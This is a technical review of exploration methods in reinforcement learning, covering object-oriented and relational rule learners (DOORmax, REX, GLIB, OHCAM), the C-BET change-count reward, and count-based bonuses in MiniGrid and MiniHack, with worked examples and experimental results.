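Factored R-max had to learn separately what "drive east" does in each cell, because walls make the result depend on both coordinates, whereas DOORmax learned once that walls block movement. But the researchers had given DOORmax terms for touching a wall, which already supplied much of that knowledge. The comparison therefore shows how much a good vocabulary helps once someone has written it. DOORmax needed less experience, but on the larger grid its computing time was 294 milliseconds per step, up from 14 on the smaller grid and almost the same as for factored R-max.

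The same researchers tried DOORmax on the first screen of the Atari game Pitfall, using a simple program that found objects by their colours. The agent learned the best route across the screen after 494 actions. One of its rules was that walking right while facing left turns the character around and moves him 8 pixels.

Ten years later, Keramati and colleagues applied a similar approach to the whole game. Their planner gave the highest possible reward to any interaction between objects that the agent had not yet seen. Within 50 episodes, the agent had discovered 21 rooms on average, and more than 80% of runs had earned a positive reward at some point. The researchers believed no earlier method had earned a positive reward without human demonstrations. The average score was still negative, at −193.5. The researchers also helped the agent considerably by reading the objects from the game's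 memory and screen and supplying actions with built-in pauses, so that each outcome was nearly predictable.

### Effects that happen only some of the time

DOORmax assumes that the same action under the same condition always has the same effect. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Compact Reinforcement-Learning Representations with Linear Regression*, extended the object-oriented model to probabilistic effects. This is difficult because different effects can look the same. In their maze, an agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it tries to go north with walls to the north and east, it stays put 90% of the time, and the observation doesn't show which wall it hit. With a wall only to the north, it stays put 80% of the time. Each observation gives a sum of unknown probabilities, and the algorithm uses linear regression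 to recover the individual values.

The method learned much faster than one that treated each combination of walls separately. However, it was given the conditions and possible effects and learned only the probabilities. Finding the possible effects is NP-hard when outcomes are random, so no efficient general method is known. Practical systems therefore search for good rules without a guarantee of finding the best ones.

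### Rules with variables

A relational rule lists preconditions, facts to add and facts to delete, and uses variables in place of particular objects. Lang, Toussaint and Kersting (2012), in *Exploration in Relational Domains for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give this rule for a robot that grabs a ball:

**grab(X)**, if X is a ball, Y is a cube and X is on Y:

- 70%: add inhand(X), delete on(X, Y)
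- 20%: add on(X, table), delete on(X, Y)
- 10%: anything else

The robot chooses only X, and the rule defines Y as the object under X. The last line covers rare accidents, such as knocking everything else off the table, so the learner doesn't need a separate rule for each one.

X can stand for any ball, so grabbing ball c and grabbing ball d provide evidence for the same rule, which also predicts what will happen when the robot grabs a ball it has never touched. In a factored state without variables, "c is on a" and "d is on b" are unrelated facts, so the robot has to learn about each ball separately. That quickly becomes impractical, because with ten objects, a single relation between two objects gives 100 possible facts and 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) similarly criticises the models in standard model-based reinforcement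 learning, which are useful for control but don't generalise naturally to new objects.

One rule can cover every object of a type only if those objects behave alike. If one door in a building is jammed, the rule for doors will be wrong for that door unless the vocabulary includes a fact such as jammed(door).

### Counting experience by rule

With so many possible states, an ordinary visit count is nearly always zero or one. Lang and colleagues replaced it with a relational count:

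count(s, a) = number of past transitions covered by the rule that applies to action a in state s

Suppose an agent has unlocked two doors and then comes to a third. An ordinary count for unlocking this door is 0, but the relational count is 2 because it is a global count of that kind of event. The agent therefore has less reason to experiment with the third door.

Lang and colleagues also considered counting individual facts, in which case the choice of fact affects which states seem familiar. In one example, the robot has seen a single state, with object 2 on the table and object 4 in its hand. If it counts the fact "object 2 is on the table", a new state with object 2 on the table and an empty hand seems familiar. If it counts "something is in the hand", that state seems new, and one in which the robot holds object 2 seems familiar.

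Their algorithm, REX, uses the relational count to choose actions. In one version, if any action in the current state has a count below 2, the agent takes the action with the lowest count. Otherwise it plans for the task reward. If it finds no good plan, it heads for a state where some action still has a low count. In one example, a robot has to build a tower and starts without rules. It puts a cube on a ball, the cube falls off, and the robot wrongly concludes that anything it puts down lands on the table. Later it puts an object on a cube, where it stays, and the learner replaces the mistaken rule with separate rules for balls and for other objects. The robot finishes the tower after twelve actions. To keep the example short, Lang and colleagues picked helpful actions where the robot would have chosen at random, so a typical run would take longer.

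In a physics simulation with cubes, balls and boxes, the robot received new objects in every round. REX came close to the best possible performance after two rounds. An agent with the same kind of rules but random exploration needed three or four, and agents without variables didn't improve from round to round. In this test, then, most of the benefit came from the variables and a smaller part from the counts.

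REX did less well in Triangle Tireworld, where a car can get a flat tyre in a place without a spare. An agent without variables had the best success rate there, although REX needed fewer actions. Lang and colleagues blamed the threshold of two experiences, which is too low for learning about rare dead ends. Rules with variables made this worse by applying an early mistake to more situations.

### Goal-literal babbling

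REX plans ahead to find unfamiliar situations. Goal-literal babbling (GLIB), which Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2021), in *GLIB*, developed, instead chooses a specific result that the agent has never achieved and tries to bring it about. A literal here is a single fact, such as holding(key). The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random fact, or a combination of two facts, that has never been true in any state so far. Also pick an action to try once it is true.
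2. Use the current rules to plan a way to reach that goal. If no plan exists, pick another goal, and after a fixed number of attempts take a random action instead.
3. Carry out the plan, followed by the chosen action.
4. Add each observed transition to the data and update the rules.

Before planning, GLIB removes goals that the current rules make pointless, such as facts that no action can change and pairs of facts that can't both be true.

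One of GLIB's test domains, Keys and Doors, has locked rooms and keys that open them. At first the agent has no useful rules, so it moves at random. After one successful move, it concludes that it can go anywhere. It then sets a goal of reaching a key, tries picking it up there, and learns the rule for picking up keys. Later it plans to enter a locked room and fails, which corrects its rule about moving. Failed plans like this one provide the data needed to correct faulty rules, though planning with such rules is normally risky. Overly restrictive rules are a more serious problem because they can keep the planner from finding any plan, so GLIB sometimes acts at random.

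Goals can contain variables or name particular objects. With variables, the goal "hold some key" stops being new after the agent picks up its first key. If goals name objects, holding each key is a new goal, which leads to more exploration but takes longer. Chitnis and colleagues tested both versions in six domains and measured how often an agent could solve planning problems with the rules it had learned. The test goals combined at least three facts, so the agent couldn't have practised them as exploration goals.

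| Domain | Objects | Possible facts | Better version of GLIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (stacking) | 5–7 | 26–50 | variables |
| Gripper (carrying balls) | 8–16 | 28–68 | variables |
| Keys and Doors | 35–93 | 132–1,169 | variables (the other was not run) |
| Triangle Tireworld | 6–15 | 43–241 | named objects |
| Exploding Blocks (blocks can be destroyed) | 5–7 | 31–57 | variables |
| Simulated robot arm | 5 | 37 | variables |

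Averaged over ten runs, the better version of GLIB clearly beat random actions, REX and the other earlier methods in every domain. It needed up to a hundred times less data than any of them in some domains, including Keys and Doors, where an agent has to fetch the right key before it can open a door and GLIB often sets goals on the far side of the door. In Triangle Tireworld, the version with variables soon ran out of goals because the domain has so few kinds of fact that nearly every pair occurred within a few steps.

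Chitnis and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, GLIB eventually learns the true rules. But one assumption is that an agent acting at random would keep revisiting every reachable situation, so the proof doesn't explain why GLIB learned faster than random exploration in the experiments.

A later system, described in *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems* (2024), supports the general idea. It creates its own symbols while exploring and uses them to plan how to reach goals. In two larger test domains, agents that explored by choosing random goals ended with success rates of 90–100%, compared with 60–70% for agents that took random actions. Always choosing the farthest goals gave about 80%, so it worked less well in these tests than choosing goals at random.

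### Finding the transitions that a rule still needs

*Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning* (Feng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that GLIB, which chooses its goals at random, struggles in larger domains. The paper introduces Baking-Large, a kitchen environment with up to 2,523 possible actions and about 1,600 possible facts. Baking two soufflés there can require more than 26 preparatory actions, so an agent rarely gets far by chance.

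They argue that a learner needs at least one example of each distinct effect, to know that the effect exists, and counterexamples to correct its preconditions. In the door example, transition 2 shows that doors can be unlocked. If the learner then assumes that the door must be red, its preconditions are too strong, and unlocking a blue door, as in transition 3, would correct them. Its preconditions are too weak if it assumes that toggling always works, which it can test by trying without the key, as in transition 1.

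Feng and colleagues got both kinds of data from an oracle, a program with access to the true rules. The oracle demonstrated every distinct effect that the tasks required. It then compared the learned preconditions with the true ones, chose a goal that would expose an error and supplied a plan to reach it. With both kinds of data, the agent consistently learned rules in Baking-Large that generalised to the test tasks, while GLIB did not. The demonstrations alone improved results in every domain, but they taught the agent all the rules only in Gripper, where three transitions were enough. An older oracle method, which searched two steps ahead for wrong predictions, failed in Baking-Large because there were too many actions to search.

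These results show which experiences are valuable, but an agent that already had the true rules wouldn't need to explore. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't autonomous and suggest that language models or people could provide the demonstrations and help choose goals.

Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, found a way to choose informative tests without an oracle. Their algorithm, OHCAM, keeps several candidate rules and looks for actions on which they disagree. It imagines several sequences of actions, takes the first action of the most informative one, and updates the scores of the candidates:

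score = (number of conditions) × log α + (number of wrong predictions) × log ε

Both α and ε lie between 0 and 1, so extra conditions and errors lower the score. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives the following scores on the four door transitions. "Toggling always unlocks the door" makes two errors and scores −4.6. "Toggling works with the key" has one condition and one error and scores −3.0. The correct rule has two conditions and no errors and scores −1.4. If the agent repeats transition 3 and a camera wrongly records that the door stayed locked, the correct rule drops to −3.7 but still has the highest score. A learner that rejects every rule with an error would have discarded it.

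OHCAM can also learn effects on objects that the action doesn't name. For example, wiping a plate may knock over a can standing on it. A simple rule for wipe(sponge, plate) refers only to the sponge and the plate, but OHCAM can link the can to the action through the fact on(can, plate). It assumes that some chain of relations connects the affected object to the action, so it can't explain an effect on an unrelated object. In six benchmark domains, agents using OHCAM's rules solved substantially more tasks than agents using earlier learners, even with noisy observations. The researchers also tested it on two tasks with a real robot arm.

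### Who supplies the predicates and actions?

The main objection to these methods is that a person must provide the vocabulary. Lang and colleagues gave their robot its predicates, its actions and a program that translated the simulator's state into facts. For example, on(a, b) was true if the two objects pressed against each other, a was higher and their horizontal positions were similar. Chitnis and colleagues wrote a similar translation by hand for GLIB's robot arm. OHCAM also starts with the predicates and the list of actions, although it learns what the actions do.

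A change outside the vocabulary can't count as an effect. Without a predicate for scratches, for example, an agent's rules can't include scratching a door as an effect. A missing predicate can also spoil the rules the agent does learn. Suppose the door example had a term for carrying a key but none for the key's colour. If the agent once tried the wrong key, DOORmax would store the current string of term values as a failure. Because it checks failures before rules, it would predict no change whenever that string recurred, even with the right key. A learner that uses probabilities would recover better, but it might conclude that keys work half the time, when they always work on the right door.

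A small vocabulary of predicates can serve many tasks. Lang and colleagues' robot used the same predicates to stack objects and to sort them into boxes by colour, and rules from the easier tasks helped with the harder ones. The designer had to describe what could change, but not which changes would be useful. However, the robot relied on exact positions from the simulator, which a camera would not provide.

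Researchers have also reduced how much a designer must provide. LOCM, a system from 2009, learned rules from sequences of actions alone, though *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions and States* (2026) notes that LOCM is a heuristic whose scope is unclear. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) presents a method that recovers complete rules when the data leave out some objects an action involves and some facts about each state. Other systems learn the predicates themselves from images.

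Actions are a separate difficulty, because GLIB can plan with an action like pick(key), but a robot has to turn that into many small movements. Some systems use a symbolic planner to guide a neural policy that produces those movements. The list of actions also need not always come from a designer. In *Predictability-Based Curiosity-Guided Action Symbol Discovery* (2025), a robot discovers its own action symbols through curiosity, then uses them to plan how to bring an object to a target position. This exploration strategy did better than the alternatives tested.

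## C-BET and the reward for rare changes

C-BET (Change-Based Exploration Transfer) rewards an agent for changes that have rarely occurred before, whatever their size. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for agents that first explore one or more environments without any task, then use the habits they learned to solve tasks in new environments. C-BET subtracts one observation from the next and counts how often that exact difference has occurred, so it needs no predicates, rules or learned representation.

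### How C-BET computes the reward

When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, C-BET records the change c and pays

intrinsic reward = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

Here N(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited the new state, and N(c) is the number of times the change has occurred. Both counts accumulate across episodes and training environments, although the algorithm occasionally resets them. If the new state has a count of 10, a change with a count of 1 gives a reward of 1/11, or 0.091, while a change with a count of 500 gives 1/510, or 0.002. "No change" also has a count, which is usually very high, so an agent that bumps into a wall or toggles a locked door without the key receives almost no reward.

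The reward is high only if both counts are low. A change with a count of 1 earns 1/2 in a state with a count of 1, but only 1/501 in a state with a count of 500. If the reward were instead the sum of two separate bonuses, 0.5/√N(s′) + 0.5/√N(c), the same change in the familiar state would still earn 0.52 out of a possible 1.

In MiniGrid, C-BET compares panoramas, each made of four 7 × 7 windows facing north, east, south and west. It uses panoramas because turning on the spot leaves them unchanged, but changes almost everything in the single window on which the agent acts. The state count still uses this forward view, so the agent can earn some reward for turning to look at a new part of the room.

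Subtraction cancels everything that stays the same, so picking up a yellow key on the agent's north side gives the same c in every room. A blue key gives a different c, and so does a yellow key on the east side. C-BET counts these changes separately, whereas one relational rule would cover them all. Door openings are harder to group because c also includes whatever the open door reveals in the next room. If every door leads to a different arrangement of objects, C-BET can count each opening as a new change.

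### Why the numbers assigned to objects matter

Parisi and colleagues use a small grid with a key and a door to explain why they count changes instead of measuring their size. Each cell holds a number for its contents, such as 5 for the key and 10 for the agent. If an empty cell holds 0, picking up the key changes one cell from 5 to 0, a distance of 5. Taking a step changes one cell from 10 to 0 and another from 0 to 10, a distance of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1. A reward based on distance would be nearly three times as large for the step, because a programmer gave the agent a larger number than the key. If the two numbers were swapped, the distance would be 7.1 for the step and 10 for picking up the key.

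They then computed three rewards from randomly collected transitions in this grid. A bonus based on state counts gave a higher reward for walking into the corners than for picking up the key. Distance divided by the square root of the state count gave higher rewards for walking in general. C-BET gave its highest reward for picking up the key, which the agent could do from only one cell. Renumbering the objects would not affect C-BET, as long as no two different changes produced the same difference.

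The example is an argument against raw distances, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel had already found useless. It is less clearly an argument against RIDE, because RIDE's network can learn to give the key more weight than the agent's position. But that weight may change during training, while a count of 3 always means three occurrences since the last reset.

### Why the counts reset at random

Counts only grow, so a reward based on them shrinks towards zero. This is harmless when the agent also receives a task reward, but an agent exploring without a task has nothing else to learn from. Once every reward is close to zero, all policies are about equally good.

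RIDE restarts its count with each episode, but Parisi and colleagues give an example in which this fails. An agent always starts in state A and can go to B or D. From B it can go to C and back as often as it likes, while D is a dead end where it can only stay. The best exploration policy would visit both branches. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent earns 1/N for each state it enters and takes six steps:

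- B, C, B, C, B, C earns 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 3.67.
- D, D, D, D, D, D earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45.

If the counts restart with every episode, these totals never change, and the agent learns to go to B every time. If the counts carry over, B and C become familiar, and D eventually gives a larger reward.

C-BET combines the two by resetting its counts with a small probability p at every step, regardless of when episodes begin, so counts usually carry over from one episode to the next. After a reset, common changes quickly regain high counts while rare ones stay low. Parisi and colleagues recommend a p of at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Since γ can be read as the agent's chance of surviving each step, this limits resets to an average of one per expected lifetime. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.01, and they used 0.001, or one reset per thousand steps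 on average.

Without the resets, the average success rate of C-BET agents on new tasks fell from 33.7% to 18.7%. Agents trained with a bonus based on state counts alone fell only from 28.4% to 27.2%. The drop for C-BET was largest after training in DoorKey, where the states look alike and few changes are possible.

### Results in MiniGrid before any task training

The experiments compared C-BET with a state-count bonus, RIDE, ICM and RND. Each agent explored for 50 million steps without a task reward. Some agents trained only in DoorKey, some only in KeyCorridor, and others alternated between three environments that together contained keys, balls, boxes and locked and unlocked doors. The researchers then placed every agent in ten environments and recorded how often it completed the task within 100 episodes, before any training on that task. They also counted unique interactions, meaning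 pick-ups, drops and toggles that produced a change not seen before. The table averages the results over the three kinds of training and the ten environments, with seven runs per method.

| Method | Episodes in which the agent completed the task | Unique interactions |
|---|---|---|
| C-BET | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| State count | 27.2% | 24.7 |
| RND | 2.5% | 7.3 |
| RIDE | 1.8% | 8.3 |
| ICM | 0.8% | 7.2 |
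| Random actions | 0.9% | 7.4 |

The success rate is a fairer measure than the number of unique interactions, which is close to what C-BET rewards. C-BET's success rate is modestly higher on average than the state count's. After training in three environments, the state-count agents did well mostly in those environments. The C-BET agents also had some success in the ObstructedMaze tasks, although no training environment had contained a key hidden in a box.

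RIDE, ICM and RND did about as well as random actions. Parisi and colleagues explain that MiniGrid is simple enough for the networks to learn quickly, after which the bonuses disappear. This makes sense for ICM and RND, but less so for RIDE, whose bonus doesn't reward prediction errors and had lasted throughout training in the original twelve-room maze. RIDE's bonus did decay in the new experiments, but the experiments don't show why. Its episodic count may also have hurt it in the way the chain example suggests.

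### Panoramic and egocentric views

The next table shows how much average success rates depend on whether the algorithm compared panoramas or the agent's ordinary forward (egocentric) views. It covers several formulas, all with random resets.

| Reward | Panoramic changes | Egocentric changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(N(s′) + N(c)), used in C-BET | 33.6% | 21.7% |
| 1/√(N(s′) × N(c)) | 30.4% | 27.2% |
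| 0.5/√N(s′) + 0.5/√N(c) | 30.4% | 19.6% |
| 1/√N(c), changes only | 18.2% | 6.6% |

A state count alone reached 28.4%, so counting only changes was worse than counting only states, even with panoramas. The agents' actions explain why. With egocentric views, turning always produces a change, and in a room full of objects that change is often unique. Agents rewarded only for such changes spent 70% of their steps turning and 5% on the three actions that can affect objects (picking up, dropping and toggling). With panoramas, turning produces no change, so agents rewarded only for changes turned less and moved forward more, in 58% of their steps. Agents with the full C-BET reward had the most balanced behaviour, spending 52% of their steps moving forward, 22% turning and 24% picking up, dropping or toggling.

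In Parisi and colleagues' own MiniGrid results, C-BET's advantage seems to depend on both combining the two counts and using panoramas, although they credit only the combination. With egocentric changes, the C-BET formula scored 21.7%, below both the state count alone and the product formula. With panoramas, the combined formulas are only a few points apart, so the exact formula seems to matter less than which views the algorithm compares.

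The panorama is also extra information that the reward uses at every step but the policy never receives. The agent's designer therefore needs a simulator that can render views in four directions at once. A robot would need a 360-degree camera, or would have to stop and turn before and after each action.

### Carrying the exploration policy to a new task

Once exploration training ends, C-BET stops paying intrinsic rewards and keeps the policy. The policy network gives each action a score, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a new task, the algorithm trains a second network on the task reward and adds the two sets of scores:

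task policy = softmax(task scores + exploration scores)

The exploration scores stay fixed. Suppose an agent stands in front of a door, and its exploration network gives toggling a score of 2 and turning left a score of 0. If the untrained task network's scores are near 0, the agent is at first e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to toggle as to turn left. If toggling is a mistake in this task, the task network can learn a score of −3 for it. The total score for toggling is then −1, which makes it about a third as likely as turning left.

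Because the agent now learns from the task reward alone, the bonus cannot change which policy is best. This reduces the risk that an agent will keep exploring instead of heading for the goal, as some did in the four-room layout that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested. A habit that doesn't suit the task can still slow learning, because the task network has to outweigh it first. For such cases, Parisi and colleagues suggest shrinking the exploration scores over time.

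Agents that had explored three environments with C-BET learned the new tasks best, and in most environments they behaved almost optimally from the start. Only C-BET solved the hardest ObstructedMaze task, in which balls block two locked doors, and it did so even without earlier exploration. With RIDE, ICM and RND, agents that explored first learned more slowly than agents that started from scratch, except in the two easiest environments.

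No method learned to solve the twelve-room maze, which RIDE had solved in 2020. The C-BET agents sometimes reached its goal before task training began, but then lost this ability. Parisi and colleagues attribute this to the task network, whose initial scores are random and can disrupt a long sequence of good moves. The fixed bias therefore helps less in tasks where the agent must take many correct actions before it receives any reward.

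### A test in which no object could change

The same researchers tested C-BET in Habitat, a simulator with realistic images of indoor scenes. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres or turn 10 degrees. Since the exact same image almost never recurs, the algorithm converted each view, and each difference between panoramas, into a short code and counted the codes. The agents explored one apartment for 2 million steps, and the researchers then measured how much of seven unfamiliar scenes each agent covered in a 500-step episode.

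C-BET covered nearly all of the first apartment, about twice as much as any other method. In the new scenes, it visited more than twice as many positions as the other methods. Several of those did worse than random movement in many scenes. When the algorithm compared egocentric views, C-BET covered less area, but still more than the other methods.

This is strong evidence that C-BET helps agents explore, but it doesn't show that the reward measures effects on the environment. The agents had no action for opening, moving or picking up anything, so every change was a change in what they saw as they moved. MiniGrid has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its panorama is centred on the agent, so a step past a wall or an object changes it, although Parisi and colleagues describe moving around as an action that changes nothing. Walking earns little reward because those changes are common, not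 because the algorithm detects that the objects stayed where they were.

### Rare changes the agent did not cause or does not need

C-BET also does not separate the changes the agent caused from other changes. Its c is close to Corcoll and Vicente's total effect, except that C-BET computes it from observations, so it includes the steps of any monster in view. Picking up the same key therefore gives a different c depending on whether a monster steps left or right at the time. In a busy environment, nearly every change could look rare, and the count would no longer distinguish picking up the key from everything else.

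Parisi and colleagues ran one test with randomness, using the colour-changing ball from the RIDE experiments. The ball changed colour when the agent chose "drop", which it could do even with empty hands. C-BET agents that trained with this ball chose "drop" 12.8% of the time, up from 6.0% without it, and their success rate on the ten tasks fell from 11.4% to 9.8%. The state-count agents were drawn to the ball even more, yet their success rate rose from 9.7% to 17.9%, because they spent less time opening and closing doors and moved around more. The test shows that C-BET tolerates a small amount of noise, but it provides little evidence about changes the agent cannot control, because the agent itself triggered every new colour.

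Rare changes are also not necessarily useful. In a building with fifty identical doors and one light switch, C-BET would come to reward flipping the switch more than opening a door, even if the goal were behind a door. The researchers acknowledge that an environment may contain dangerous states or harmful objects that would attract a C-BET agent, and they say that a self-driving car must not run people over out of curiosity. They hope that changes that take several steps, such as opening a locked door, will be both rare and important. This is plausible in MiniGrid, where the designers included few objects without a purpose.

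They also argue that some objects are interesting to anyone, such as a doorbell, which people still want to press after pressing hundreds. The formula captures this only in part, because N(c) counts the agent's own experience. The reward for ringing the bell therefore falls with each press and recovers only after a reset, though the habit of ringing it remains in the trained policy.

### Later tests of C-BET

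In 2021, Adkins, Dean and colleagues carried over the change counts as well as the policy to try to keep the agent curious while it learned a task. According to Narayanan and Anantharaman (2023), in *A Survey of research in Deep Learning for Robotics*, this improved neither task performance nor the number of interactions per episode in MiniGrid. The policy apparently already contained the useful part of the earlier exploration.

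Arapu, in *Sparse Rewards Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis from 2024, replaced the random resets with a factor that grows with the number of training steps t:

intrinsic reward = (1 + ln t) / (N(s′) + N(c))

The agent then never forgets what it has done, but the factor grows very slowly, reaching only 18 after 25 million steps, while the count of a common state can be in the thousands. The change count also has little effect on the reward when the state count is large. In a state with a count of 5,000, a change with a count of 1 earns only about 10% more than one with a count of 500. Arapu observed that the modified agents often behaved much like agents with a plain state-count bonus.

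The results in the thesis are also less favourable to the original method. After training in three environments, the state-count agents had higher success rates than the C-BET agents in six of the seven environments that Arapu compared in detail, including one of the mazes with hidden keys. In the seventh, where the agent must cross a field of lava, every method did badly. Arapu had enough computing power for only half as much exploration training as Parisi and colleagues, which may have hurt C-BET more than the simpler state-count bonus. One of the six was a room with moving obstacles that the agent should avoid. C-BET's low score there fits the concern about harmful changes, but the obstacles move by themselves, so the agent may have earned reward for changes it didn't cause.

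C-BET's value also depends on the learning algorithm. Ferrao and Cunha (2025), in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, added it to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. C-BET showed signs of helping in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. In MiniGrid, where C-BET first succeeded, DreamerV3 already fell short of the best policy, and adding C-BET lowered its returns further.

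## Choosing which features to count in MiniHack

C-BET counts states and changes in MiniGrid, where an observation contains little besides a map of nearby cells. In MiniHack, an observation has several parts, and how well counting works depends heavily on which part the method counts. The designer therefore needs a feature extractor, a hand-written or learned function that keeps only part of the state for counting or comparison.

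### What a MiniHack agent observes

MiniHack is a toolkit for building small tasks from NetHack, a dungeon game that generates its levels at random. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with two kinds of task. In navigation tasks, the agent has to reach a goal, sometimes past monsters or lava. In skill tasks, it has to use objects such as wands and potions, and it can choose from 75 actions.

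In the main experiments, every observation had three parts:

- a symbolic map of 79 × 21 cells, which shows the agent, monsters, objects and terrain
- a vector of statistics, such as the agent's coordinates, hit points, strength and the number of turns so far
- a text message, such as "the door opens"

The game supplies all three with their meanings attached, so grounding is not a problem. The message comes closest to describing an effect, because the game often prints it in response to an action. However, the game also prints messages for some actions that change nothing, such as walking into a wall.

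### Why exploration methods need an episodic count

*NovelD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of BeBold. Its aim is to stop agents from spending a long time in one new corridor while neglecting the others. If e(s) is the RND error for state s, the intrinsic reward for moving from s to s′ is

max(e(s′) − α · e(s), 0) if s′ is new in this episode, and 0 otherwise

Suppose α is 0.5 and an agent walks from a familiar room with an error of 0.2 into an unfamiliar one with an error of 1.0. It earns 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. It earns nothing for walking back or for entering the second room again. Zhang and colleagues added the first-visit condition to BeBold because an agent could otherwise collect reward by going back and forth between a new state and the one before it.

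The condition was essential. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed the episodic counts from NovelD, RIDE and AGAC, a method that rewards an agent for acting differently from a second policy trained to imitate it. Without the counts, none of the three methods learned on the main MiniGrid test. On other MiniGrid tasks, they either failed or learned much more slowly, as RIDE did in one of the mazes.

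Standard NovelD failed on all but two of 16 MiniHack tasks because it counts whole observations. These include the game's statistics, where a turn counter rises after almost every action. Nearly every observation is therefore new, so NovelD's first-visit condition excludes almost nothing.

### Counting positions, messages or maps

Henaff and colleagues then tested three versions of NovelD that left the turn counter out of the episodic count. One counted only the agent's position, one only the message, and one only the map. The table shows which events each version would count as new, assuming that the level is fully visible and has no monsters, and that each message has not appeared before in the episode.

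| Event | Whole observation | Position | Message | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping onto an unvisited floor cell | new | new | seen (blank) | new |
| Stepping back | new | seen | seen (blank) | seen |
| Picking up a wand in the agent's own cell | new | seen | new | seen |
| Returning to an earlier cell after opening a door | new | seen | seen (blank) | new |

With position counts, the agent solved MiniHack's version of MultiRoom but failed on Freeze, in which it must pick up a magic item and use it. With message counts, it solved Freeze but failed on MultiRoom. More broadly, position counts worked very well on the nine navigation tasks and failed on all seven skill tasks, while message counts worked very well on the skill tasks and poorly on the navigation tasks.

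The messages explain this result. To solve Freeze with a wand, the agent walks to the wand, picks it up and gives the command to zap it. Each step produces a new message, so a message count gives intrinsic reward all the way to the solution, while a position count gives none once the agent has reached the wand. In a chain of rooms, however, the agent gets no message for entering a new room if the doors start open, but sees one each time it opens a closed door. Henaff and colleagues found that this small difference could decide whether message counts worked.

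Map counts were sensitive to doors for another reason. An agent using them solved a six-room task when the doors started open, but failed when they started closed. Opening a door changes its symbol on the map, so every cell the agent then returns to produces a map it has not seen before. If the agent opens five doors, the same cell in the first room can earn the bonus six times. Opening a door is a real effect, but this count rewards the agent for walking back through old rooms afterwards.

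Counting a better feature did not make RIDE succeed. Henaff and colleagues tried RIDE with position counts and with message counts on one navigation task and one skill task, and it never earned a positive reward in any run. Samvelyan and colleagues had also used position counts for RIDE, and it did no better than plain IMPALA on most tasks.

### Global and episodic counts compared

All three versions of NovelD kept its global novelty term, so the 2022 experiments could not show how a global count would do alone. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, tested the two kinds of count separately. (A contextual MDP is a decision process whose environment can differ between episodes.) With f as the feature extractor, the bonuses were

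global bonus = 1 / √N(f(s))

episodic bonus = 1 if f(s) is new in this episode, and 0 otherwise

They also tested the product of the two. The main task was a six-room version of MultiRoom with lava walls that end the episode if the agent touches them. In KeyRoom, the agent has to find a key and open the door to a small room that contains the exit. In Corridors, it has to find the exit among several passages. The table gives the average reward over five runs. A score near 1 means the agent solved the task reliably. Agents without a bonus scored close to 0.

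| Task | Number of maps | Feature | Global | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | position | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| MultiRoom | 3 | position | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| MultiRoom | 5 | position | 0.23 | 0.98 | – |
| MultiRoom | 10 | position | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| MultiRoom | unlimited | position | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | unlimited | message | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| KeyRoom | unlimited | message | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
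| Corridors | 1 | position | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

With a global count of positions, the score fell from 0.99 on one map to 0.00 on unlimited maps, but a global count of messages scored 0.99 on the same unlimited maps. Global counts can therefore work in procedurally generated environments, depending on which feature is counted. In KeyRoom, position counts did not solve the task with either bonus, probably because an agent has the same position whether or not it holds the key.

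The score of 0.99 for messages in MultiRoom seems to conflict with the 2022 result, in which message counts failed there. Doors probably explain much of the difference, because the agent had to open them in the 2023 task and each opening produced a useful message.

Corridors shows the weakness of episodic counts that Parisi and colleagues illustrated with their two-branch example. If only one of ten corridors leads to the goal and an episode is just long enough to walk down one, every corridor earns the same episodic bonus. An agent that settles on one corridor then has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly. A global count would lead it to try the others.

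### Why messages carry over from one map to another

The 2023 study explains these results through the value of a feature. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. Many states can share one feature, such as the agent standing on a particular cell. The study defines the feature's value as the lowest value among those states, so a feature has a high value only if every state that shares it does.

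Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. A cell two steps from the goal has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. On another map, the cell with the same coordinates might be twenty steps from the goal and have a value of 0.12. By the time the agent reaches a map on which that cell matters, a global count may have shrunk the bonus for going there to almost nothing. The message "the door opens" is a good sign on every map, so an agent that has learned to seek it on old maps also makes progress on new ones.

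Henaff and colleagues measured how similar these values were across pairs of randomly drawn maps, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of values are proportional. The average was 0.198 for positions in MultiRoom, 0.951 for messages in MultiRoom and 0.991 for messages in KeyRoom. As the explanation predicts, the global bonus failed with positions in MultiRoom and succeeded with messages in both environments.

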